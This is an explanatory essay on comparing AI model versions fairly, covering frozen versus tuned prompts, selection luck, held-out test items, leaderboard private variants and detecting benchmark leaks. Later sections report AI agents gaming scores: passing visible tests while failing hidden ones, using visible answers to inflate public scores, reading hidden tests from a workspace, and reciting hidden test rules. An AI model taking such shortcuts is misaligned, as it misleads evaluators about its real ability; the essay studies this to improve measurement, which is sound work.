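Tuned prompts are the better basis for a claim about what a new version can do, because they come closer to giving both versions equal help. The frozen-prompt result is also worth reporting, since it takes one extra run and shows existing users what will happen if they switch versions and change nothing else.

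### How a frozen prompt made GPT-4 look worse

A 2023 dispute shows how misleading results from a fixed prompt can be. In July of that year, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one task, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Futurism's quotation from the paper's first edition. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

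All the numbers in that first test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The reply argued that the model's behavior had changed but its ability had not, because neither version did the arithmetic.

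Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers of their own, and ran both versions with and without the request to think step by step. The revised paper therefore contains a complete four-cell table for two versions of a language model:

| GPT-4 version | Plain question | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The June version scores 32.9 points lower than the March version with the step-by-step prompt, but only 8.6 points lower with the plain question. Most of the larger drop therefore comes from the interaction between the model version and the prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, the March version wrote out its working in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version did not follow the instruction and answered in about four characters.

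A model that always answered "prime" would get 50% on the revised set, so the March version's 84% looks like evidence of some real ability. The critics may have seen no such ability because none of their non-primes had a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have classified those easy cases correctly and answered "prime" for the rest.

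The code-writing test had a similar fault. Chen and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as the model delivered it. The June version had started adding text around its programs, so it failed even where the program may have been correct.

The results are good evidence that applications relying on the old prompts would have broken, which was one of the paper's main concerns. They do not show that the June version had lost the ability to test for primes. Showing that would have required a prompt that got the June version to write out its working, and neither prompt in the table did. When scores on a frozen prompt fall suddenly, a tester should check some answers for missing reasoning, new formatting or refusals, and try to repair the prompt before reporting a lost ability.

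### Testers who are new to the evaluation

P2 may be better than P1 because the team learned how version B responds, or because it had spent months reading failed answers to these items. The four cells can't separate those two kinds of learning. This was not a problem in the picture experiment, because every participant was new to the task and had used only one generator for it.

A team can adopt that feature by recruiting people who have never worked on the evaluation, assigning them at random to version A or version B without saying which, and giving them all the same instructions, time and number of attempts. The difference between the two groups' scores measures the gain under equal and limited help. The team can also compare P2 with the newcomers' prompts for version B, running both on version B. If P2 does much better, much of its advantage probably comes from experience with the test,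 though the team may also be better at writing prompts.

People vary widely in how well they write prompts, so a handful of newcomers is not enough. The effect of the DALL-E upgrade was only 0.19 standard deviations, and measuring it well took hundreds of people in each group. Newcomers may also have read about a public test or formed habits from long use of version A, so the team should ask about both before assigning them.

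A prompt-tuning program can take the place of a newcomer and costs less. It can start from the same bare instruction for each version, with no access to earlier prompts. But if the program relies on a language model, that model's training data may have included the test if it is public.

### When the old model has been withdrawn

Replay requires a working copy of the old model, but providers retire old models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares how much notice they give. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Kim lists DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 as retired, so outsiders can no longer repeat the picture experiment through OpenAI's service.

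A retirement notice is therefore the signal to run the old model with the newest prompts available, even unfinished ones. Testers who use open models can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but that does not by itself let outsiders run them.

If version A disappears before the team has tried P2 on it, only the scores of 60, 66 and 74 remain. The team can still report a model effect of 6 points and a prompting effect of 8, with the model changed first. It can't calculate the model's share averaged over both orders, but it can estimate a range. If P2 would have added between 0 and 8 points to version A's score, that share is between 6 and 10 points. If P2 would have lowered version A's score, the share is above 10.

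The team might also try both prompts on a related older model that is still running. This would be weak evidence about version A, because swapping prompts between models has given mixed results, but it may reveal a prompt that helps nearly every model. The team can also rescore saved answers from the spring if the answer key changes.

If the team did not save P1 either, it has only the two original scores. It can say that version B with P2 scored 14 points higher than version A with P1, but it can't tell how much of that gain came from the model and how much from the prompt.

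## Tuning prompts without fitting them to the scored items

The team in the invented example wrote 20 prompts for version B, ran them all on the 400 test items, and kept the highest-scoring one, P2. The team reported P2's score of 74%, which is probably too high because they used the same answers to choose the prompt and to measure it.

### Why the best of 20 prompts scores too high

Suppose the 20 prompts are equally good, and each would score 70% on an unlimited supply of similar items. On any particular 400 items, their scores will differ a little. One prompt happens to suit a few more of these items and scores 72%, while another scores 69%. The team picks the prompt that scored 72%, but it would score about 70% on 400 new items, because the extra 2 points came from selection luck. Rerunning it on the old items would not reveal this, because the items that happened to suit it are still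 there.

A short formula gives the approximate size:

selection luck ≈ standard error × expected maximum × √(1 − correlation)

The standard error is the typical distance between one prompt's score and its long-run value. For accuracy near 70% on 400 items, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points.

The expected maximum is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.87 for 20 draws.

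The prompts' scores are correlated because all 20 prompts are tested on the same items. Each prompt's error has a shared part and a part specific to that prompt. An easy set of items raises all the scores together, so the shared part doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, and it averages to zero over many sets of items. If the correlation between the prompts' scores is ρ, the specific part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. The highest-scoring prompt is the one with the largest specific part, which on average equals the expected maximum times that standard deviation.

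With a correlation of 0.75, any two prompts get different marks on about 42 of the 400 items. The formula gives 2.3 × 1.87 × 0.5, or about 2 points. A team can estimate the correlation from its saved answers by comparing which items each pair of prompts gets right.

| Prompts tried | Expected maximum | Selection luck in points (400 items, accuracy 70%, correlation 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
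| 5 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.7 |

The amount that luck adds to the best prompt's score grows slowly with the number of prompts and faster as the test shrinks. Going from 20 prompts to 100 adds less than a point, but cutting the test from 400 items to 100 doubles the amount. More varied prompts also increase it, to about 3 points for 20 prompts whose scores have a correlation of 0.5.

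The formula assumes the prompts are equally good. If some are better, part of the winner's lead is real, and luck adds less than the formula gives. If the prompts' true scores vary as much as the random errors in their measured scores, the highest-scoring of 20 prompts would score about 3 points above the average prompt, and half of that lead would be luck.

The formula also assumes that the team wrote all 20 prompts before seeing any results. Testers who read the failed answers and write the next prompt to fix them can fit their prompts much more closely to the items, so the formula's result may be too low for them.

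### Separate items for tuning and scoring

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another.

1. Before writing any prompts, divide the items at random into tuning items and scoring items. Keep near-copies together, so that all warehouse questions built on the same template are on the same side.
2. Write and compare prompts using only the tuning items.
3. Write down the chosen prompt, the scaffold, the settings and the scoring program.
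4. Run that combination on the scoring items and report the result, whatever it is.
5. If anybody then changes the prompt because of that result, treat the scoring items as tuning items and find new ones.

The tuning set can be smaller than the scoring set. With few tuning items, the team may choose a slightly worse prompt, but that prompt's score on the scoring items will not be inflated. Setting aside 100 of 400 items for tuning raises the standard error of the final score only from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

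If the team can't spare even that many items, it can split them into halves, choose the best prompt on each half, score that prompt on the other half and average the two scores. The best prompt may differ between the halves, so the average measures the team's method of choosing a prompt rather than any one prompt.

The team in the example is lucky enough to have more items, because its 400 came from a larger public pool. It draws 400 others that played no part in choosing P2 and fills all four cells of the replay again:

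| | Old prompt (P1) | New prompt (P2) | Gain from the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| Version B | 66 | 72 | 6 |
| Gain from the new version | 6 | 9 | |

Only version B's score with P2 changed, falling from 74 to 72. The team had chosen P2 by that score, so selection luck should appear there. The other three scores stayed the same, which suggests that the new items are no harder. The team therefore attributes 2 points of the 14-point gain to selection luck, as the formula predicted, leaving 12. Averaged over both orders, the model's share falls from 8.5 points to 7.5 and the prompt's share from 5.5 to 4.5.

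Real results are rarely this clear. The difference between two scores on separate sets of 400 items has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point drop in one cell would mean little without the other cells and the formula.

If the score drops much more than the formula predicts while scores with other prompts hold steady, that suggests the prompt contains advice that fits only particular tuning items. The lack of a drop doesn't rule this out, because near-copies on both sides of the split would hide the problem. This test also can't detect whether version B's developer trained on the 400 new items, which were public.

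### A logged and equal tuning budget

If testers try 20 prompts on the new version and two on the old one, selection luck inflates the new version's score by about 2.1 points and the old one's by 0.6. With 20 prompts each, the inflation is about the same for both versions and mostly cancels in the comparison. It does not cancel completely if one version is less sensitive to wording, because that version's prompt scores are more closely correlated and choosing the best one inflates its score less.

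The log should have a line for every prompt or scaffold anyone tried, including abandoned ones, with the date, model version, items, score and cost. Without the abandoned attempts, a reader can't tell whether the winner was chosen from three attempts or three hundred.

Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* is a good example of such a log without separate scoring items. Cline makes a scaffold for coding agents, and in 2026 it had an agent improve that scaffold for the model Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 command-line tasks. The first run solved 69 tasks. After about 17 hours and $680, the improved scaffold solved 77, then 79 in a confirmation run.

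Cline describes each experiment, including those that failed, and the changes look useful beyond this test. Five of the original failures happened because the scaffold gave up when the model's provider was busy, and the agent fixed this by adding retries. But the confirmation run used the same 89 tasks, so it checked that the result was not a fluke of one run, but not that the improvement would carry over to other tasks. On 89 tasks with accuracy near 80%, choosing the best of 20 equally good scaffolds would add about 4 points by luck, assuming the scaffolds' scores have a correlation of 0.75. Comparing the score of 79 with another model's result also requires knowing whether that model had 17 hours of tuning.

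### Limiting what testers learn from each score

Sometimes many people have to measure their progress on the same hidden items, as in a machine-learning contest with a public ranking. Each score they receive tells them a little about the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule for giving out less of this information:

1. The organiser keeps a record of the participant's best announced score.
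2. When a new entry arrives, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If it beats the record by more than a set margin, the organiser announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old record.

The participant never sees the small score changes that are mostly chance. With a margin of 5 points, there can be only about 20 announced improvements between 0% and 100%, so the participant gets little information from the scores however many entries they send.

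Blum and Hardt proved that this limits the error of the announced best score, even if the participant uses all earlier feedback to design each entry. For k entries and n items, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows only logarithmically with k, so a hundred times more entries makes little difference. With exact scores, a participant who tries to manipulate the ranking can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). No rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n).

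They also tested a version that sets its margin automatically. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers chosen by coin flip, ordinary scoring soon showed large false progress. Under the Ladder, the false progress was no more than the best random guess would show by luck. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own scoring, so the rule would have done honest participants very little harm.

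The guarantee is weak for small tests: with 400 items and 20 entries, the theorem allows an error of tens of points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness that lets participants severely overfit a Ladder ranking when there are few items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so colleagues who share what they learn should use a single record.

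A small team can still use the rule when tuning prompts. One person holds the items and tells the prompt writers only when a prompt beats the last winner by a large enough margin. In the self-adjusting version, that margin is the standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two prompts. If the prompts get different marks on 42 of 400 items, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the new prompt must get at least seven more items right. The final score should still come from separate items.

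### Averaging over many prompts and formats

Testers who report an average over prompts fixed in advance don't pick the best-scoring prompt, so they don't need to correct the score for a lucky pick. The obstacle is that 100 prompts require 100 times as many answers as one.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method for estimating scores across many prompts without running every prompt on every item. The tester runs a small share of the prompt–item pairs, chosen so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often. A statistical model then estimates how helpful each prompt is and how hard each item is, and uses the difference between the two to predict the missing results. This gives an estimate of the whole range of scores across prompts. The median represents a typical prompt, the 95th percentile what an expert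 prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th percentile what a novice might get.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval with 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. PromptEval accurately estimated the range of scores across templates using about as many answers as running two templates in full. For the median score, 200 answers, under 1% of the total, were usually enough, but estimating the extremes took more.

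They also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Averaged over all subjects, the choice of template made little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Much of that gap could be chance, because each subject has only about 250 questions. If accuracy is 70% and the correlation between templates' results on the same question is 0.75, the scores of 100 equally good templates would spread over about 7 points by chance. No template was consistently best across models.

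The order of the answer options needs the same treatment, because a model that tends to choose the first option does well on a test where the first option is usually right. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, examined 31 small models fine-tuned to choose a label from a list. On four benchmarks where the correct option was mostly in one position, they ran every item with the options in both orders and averaged the two scores. For each model, they then listed the benchmarks on which it scored at least 5 points lower than the model it was fine-tuned from. Averaging, instead of using only the original order, changed the list for 11 of the 31 models. It removed three entries and added eight losses that the original order had hidden.

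### Why older benchmarks held up better than expected

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost ten years. Many suspected that much of the apparent progress came from fitting the classifiers to the test images.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets with new images from the original sources, labelled under the original instructions. Models from a decade of research all did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

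But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models' lead grew slightly on the new images, whereas it would have shrunk if it had come from fitting the old ones. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet images and 44.0% on the new ones, while one of the best models of 2018 scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The newer model's lead was therefore 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new. Across all the models, each additional point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

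Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They built other ImageNet sets from the same collection of correctly labelled images, changing only how readily human labellers had to recognise an image for it to be included. This moved average accuracy by about 14 points, more than the drop they were trying to explain. Their results can't rule out fitting that inflated every model's score equally, but such fitting would not distort comparisons between models.

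Kaggle contests provided a cleaner test. Participants see their scores on one set of answers throughout a contest, and a second set is used once to decide the final ranking. Both sets usually come from the same data, so a difference in difficulty is less of a problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its writers were "deeply surprised" by the finding.

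There were exceptions. In a contest with nearly 2,000 participants to detect signs of the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to the team semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests where public and private scores differed widely.

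Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who react only to clear improvements are following something like the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues added that researchers try only a narrow range of models, so they have fewer chances to find one that fits the test by luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, and showed that this allows a test set to be reused more before models overfit to it. In the formula for selection luck, similar mistakes mean a high correlation.

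The size of the tests may be an even simpler reason. The original ImageNet set that researchers tuned on had 50,000 images. At an accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.75, the formula predicts that choosing the best of 1,000 equally good models would add only about 0.3 points by luck, so the 2019 findings do not contradict it.

Tests of language models are often far smaller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 entries were equally good, with accuracy near 50% and a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, luck would raise the winner's score by almost 10 points. The real entries differed widely in quality, so the effect was probably smaller, but the organisers acknowledged the risk.

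### Private variants on a chat leaderboard

Developers can also try many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site's operators let developers test unreleased variants privately and then publish the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4.

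The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to measure how much scores could differ by chance alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that a claimed boost of 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* itself gives the simulated boost as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's own simulation gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which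 shrank towards zero as new visitors voted. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that choosing a variant that is truly better is not a distortion, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

Overlapping margins mean that the two copies differed only by chance, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that chance. The identical copies' margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. Different visitors vote on each variant, so the errors in the variants' scores are almost uncorrelated, and the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 21 points by luck. More votes per variant make the standard error smaller, which explains much of the difference from LMArena's figure of 11 points. A gain of either size could reorder closely ranked models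 but could not turn a weak model into a leading one.

The operators were also right that new votes fix the problem, for the same reason that separate scoring items do. If the early votes still count, an equal number of new ones only halves the effect of luck on the score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several private variants, but a score from before release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

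### Agents that tune against visible scores

An AI agent can revise its work hundreds of times in response to a score, so it may fit the test much more closely than a person who tries 20 prompts would.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to a whole operating system. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test does both in one query.

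Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but they did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points under three different search methods. Longer programs had larger gaps, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more time to search did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings widened it.

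Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a measured score without doing the intended work. The term may be too strong for part of the gap, because an agent that built each feature as intended but made mistakes in combining them would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Whatever the reason, the gap shows how far a visible score can overstate the program's quality.

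Shortcuts were easier to identify in *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which asked 13 agents to improve machine-learning programs over many rounds while a simulated user pressed for a higher public score. The agents could see the answers used to compute that score, but not a second, hidden set. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent used the visible answers to raise the public score without improving the program. In a smaller trial, the public score reached 100% in every run while accuracy on the hidden answers stayed near 81%. More capable agents took such shortcuts more often, so a comparison of successive versions could overstate the newer one's improvement.

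The selection-luck formula does not apply to a 19-point gap like this one, because it accounts for chance but not for the use of known answers. Teams that let a program tune their prompts should therefore keep the scoring items and their answers from it. Explicitly telling agents not to exploit the public score also helps. In one of the study's experiments, this cut the share of runs with shortcuts from 100% to 8.3%. Because some runs still had shortcuts, the team also needs a score on items that the program never saw.

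## Keeping items held out and finding out when they have leaked

The team in the invented example removed selection luck by scoring its prompt on 400 new items, but these were also public, so version B may have been trained on them. A held-out item is one that testers keep out of both prompt tuning and model training until they score a model on it. Keeping it out of training is harder, because another company does the training and usually leaves no public record of it.

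### Setting up a reserve

A reserve is a stock of held-out items. Each use gives the items another chance to leak, so it makes sense to divide the reserve at the start. Suppose a team has 1,200 unpublished items:

1. Divide them at random into four sets of 300, keeping near-copies together.
2. Decide in advance how often to use each set. One comparison, with the old and new versions both running on the set, is a cautious limit.
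3. After the last planned use, retire the set. The team can then tune prompts on it, or publish it so that outsiders can check the items for faults.
4. Write replacements before the reserve runs out.

Smaller sets give less precise scores. At an accuracy of 70%, a score on 300 items has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 1.3 points on all 1,200. A team that expects small gains needs fewer, larger sets.

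Random division also makes the sets about equally hard. If a later model does much better on a retired, published set than on an unused one, exposure is a likely reason. The comparison is much weaker evidence of exposure when the sets come from different sources. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a test of changing real software, has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks built from the private code of start-up companies. According to the software company Morph, Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale AI's standardized rankings in October 2026, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private-code tasks. The 10-point gap could come from exposure, or the start-ups' code could be harder. Scale Labs does not publish results for the held-out set.

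An access log should list everyone who has opened the held-out items and every model that has received them, with the date and the route. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, records how the researchers reached each of 18 models. They reached six through resellers and one through a custom connection instead of the developer's own service. A tester who sends held-out items through a reseller gives copies to both the reseller and the developer.

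*SlopBench* labelled 74 of its 112 tasks as public and 38 as held out, but published all of them in plain text and counted all of them in every score. Roongta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest withholding the 38 in a future run. But any model trained after the release may have had those tasks in its training data, so a future run would need new held-out items.

A log can also miss unintended access. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which the agent could read the hidden tests from its workspace. Testers can prevent this by running the hidden tests on a separate machine.

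**Agreements with providers.** Testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its provider. An agreement should settle whether the provider may train on the queries, how long it may keep them, who may read them and whether the same terms bind any reseller. The tester generally can't check that the provider complies. Testers can keep the answer key private by sending only the questions and scoring the replies elsewhere, although a provider that has the questions can work out answers itself. Testers who run an open model on their own machines don't have to send the items to a provider.

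A **marker string**, often called a canary string, is a long random string that the makers of an evaluation put in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. This works only if developers do the search, and it misses copies without the string. Somebody who pastes the warehouse question into a forum will probably leave the marker out. If a model can complete the marker from its first half, its training data included the string, but the source may have been a page about the evaluation that contained no items.

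Scale AI tried a legal deterrent instead. It built its public tasks from code under "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. It hoped developers would leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble.

Items written after a model's training data ends can't have been in that data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites work arguing that using such items is the only lasting solution. A comparison between versions needs items newer than both versions' training data. If an item appeared after version A's data ended but before version B's did, only version B could have trained on it, which biases the comparison towards B.

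A developer's stated cut-off date may cover the main training run but not later stages. A new test item can also draw on old material. If a tester writes a task in 2026 about a software bug fixed in 2022, the model's training data may include the fix.

### What the leak tests can prove

Testers can look for leaks in four main ways:

| Leak test | What the tester does | What a match shows | What else could explain it |
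|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Searches the training data for long runs of words from an item | The shared words were in the data | A common phrase, or a source that both texts quote |
| Completion | Gives the model the start of an item and compares the rest | Probable exposure, if the rest contains details that are hard to guess | Good guessing |
| Reproduction | Lets the model keep writing and looks for other items from the test | Very probable exposure to those items | Items that can be worked out from one another |
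| Hidden requirements | Looks for rules that appear only in the hidden tests | Knowledge of the tests or the reference solution | Common conventions or public documentation |

Checking for text overlap requires the training data, which usually only the developer has. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, the mathematician Jason Rute quoted the developers of a theorem-proving model, who had filtered their training data for runs of 13 matching words or word pieces. They had also "explicitly removed" problems from three mathematics competitions. Rute asked whether the model's 80.7% score therefore left out those problems, which are among the hardest in the test. A developer's report therefore has to state whether items were removed from the training data or from the test.

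Overlap with training data doesn't by itself show how much exposure raised the score. Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared test items that closely resembled a model's training data with items that did not. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that they found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two programming benchmarks. Memorization may explain some of the gap, but items that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

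For a completion test, the tester might give the model the start of an item, such as "A warehouse holds 240 boxes and ships 35 a day. After how many". Any competent model can continue with "days". Continuing with "full days are fewer than 100 left" is better evidence of a leak, because the threshold of 100 is hard to guess. One such match could still be luck, so testers need many items.

Other methods measure how much probability the model assigns to an item's wording, because it should assign more to text it has trained on. But common wording also gets high probability, and *Autonomous Research Agents* describes these methods as "noisy and contested".

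### Base models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study, used reproduction to test four base models. A base model has finished its main training on text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and then a question from the same benchmark. After answering, a base model tends to write another question in the same format. The researchers let each model continue and checked whether the new questions were real test items.

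An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. They also excluded every item already in the input.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited more than any other model across 20 benchmarks. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, together with the reference programs. One of the copied problems contained the original's misspelling, "examble". In another run, 14 of the next 15 science questions it wrote matched the test file completely and in the same order.

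| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items reproduced (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items reproduced (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items reproduced (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main items reproduced (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on the 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
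| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| Points lost | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 16.6 |

The last three rows show the effect of marking every leaked item wrong in the models' ordinary test runs. ERNIE falls from first place to last. The reproduction is hard to explain unless the models trained on the test items or copies of them, but the rescored averages are a poor estimate of what the models can do.

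Marking leaked items wrong is too harsh, because the model might have solved some of them without having seen them. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE answered 265 of the 448 questions correctly, or 59%. Marking the 155 leaked questions wrong leaves 147 correct answers, or 33%. But ERNIE got those 147 from the 293 questions it had not reproduced, a score of 50% on those questions. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the full test. ERNIE's ability on GPQA-Main is therefore probably much closer to 50% than to 33%.

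Excluding leaked items from the score, as in the 50% figure, is fairer than marking them wrong. The score can still mislead if the leaked items are easier or harder than the rest, or if the model has seen other items that it didn't recite.

The rescoring also counts some matches that don't indicate a leak. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande. The researchers warn against treating this as leakage, but the rescoring still marks those items wrong. Those items account for more than a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

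A low count of leaked items doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the questions, either. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with more thorough tests and its own reference programs. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of these questions in full, but only 6.1% counted as leaked under the strict rule, because its programs usually didn't match the reference programs. Rescoring therefore lowered its HumanEval score by 96 points but its HumanEval+ score by only 6. Under a looser rule that requires only the question to match, ERNIE's average loss over the 20 benchmarks is 24.2 points instead of 16.6.

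Even the looser rule finds only what a model writes out, so it can miss an answer the model learned from a paraphrase or an item that a different prompt would bring up. For MMLU, the researchers also stopped the output after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for only a few further questions. They state that finding no matches does not prove the training data were clean.

Most testers compare finished chat models, which are harder to examine this way. Training to follow instructions teaches a model to stop after its answer, and many providers don't let outsiders turn that behavior off. When a chat model recites nothing, that is therefore weaker evidence against a leak than these researchers had when a base model recited nothing.

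### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

Agents often have to satisfy tests they can't see. If an agent states a requirement of those tests before anything in the task has revealed it, the requirement must have come from somewhere else. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Schaeffer and Räuker looked for this on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they found that Kimi K3.1 Pro presented hidden rules as its own instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old one.

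The benchleaking researchers repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0. During ordinary work, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on nine tasks and K3 on one. The researchers also wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed requirements found only in the hidden tests for 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so for six.

In one of these tasks, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden tests allowed for all four voices, although the task gave none. Music textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so this example alone could reflect general knowledge. Asking a model to list instructions may also encourage it to invent plausible ones, some of them right by chance, and the automatic judge that decided what counted may have made mistakes. But both versions faced the same tasks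 and the same judge, so neither problem easily explains a difference of 34 to six. It is even harder to explain as a guess the rule that K3.1 Pro kept following after the task contradicted it.

This difference is more worrying for a version comparison than a leak that affects both versions equally, because it can create an apparent gain. It does not measure the size of that gain, because a model can state a hidden rule and still fail the task, or follow a rule it would have chosen anyway.

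A team can screen its own agents' records with a judge model and have people read whatever it flags. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) provides a scale for this, on which 0 means no evidence of a leak, 1 a possible leak, 2 clear access to forbidden material that was not enough to pass the task, and 3 access to the answer that led to a pass. Suspected exposure in training always scores at least 1. General signs that a model expects a test, such as the references to a "grader" that LatchBio found in Kimi K3, do not show whether it has seen particular items.

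### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The best-known case of a public evaluation losing its value involves two benchmarks for fixing software. Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests the model hasn't seen. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked for faults. It became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

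OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI gave two reasons not to trust further gains.

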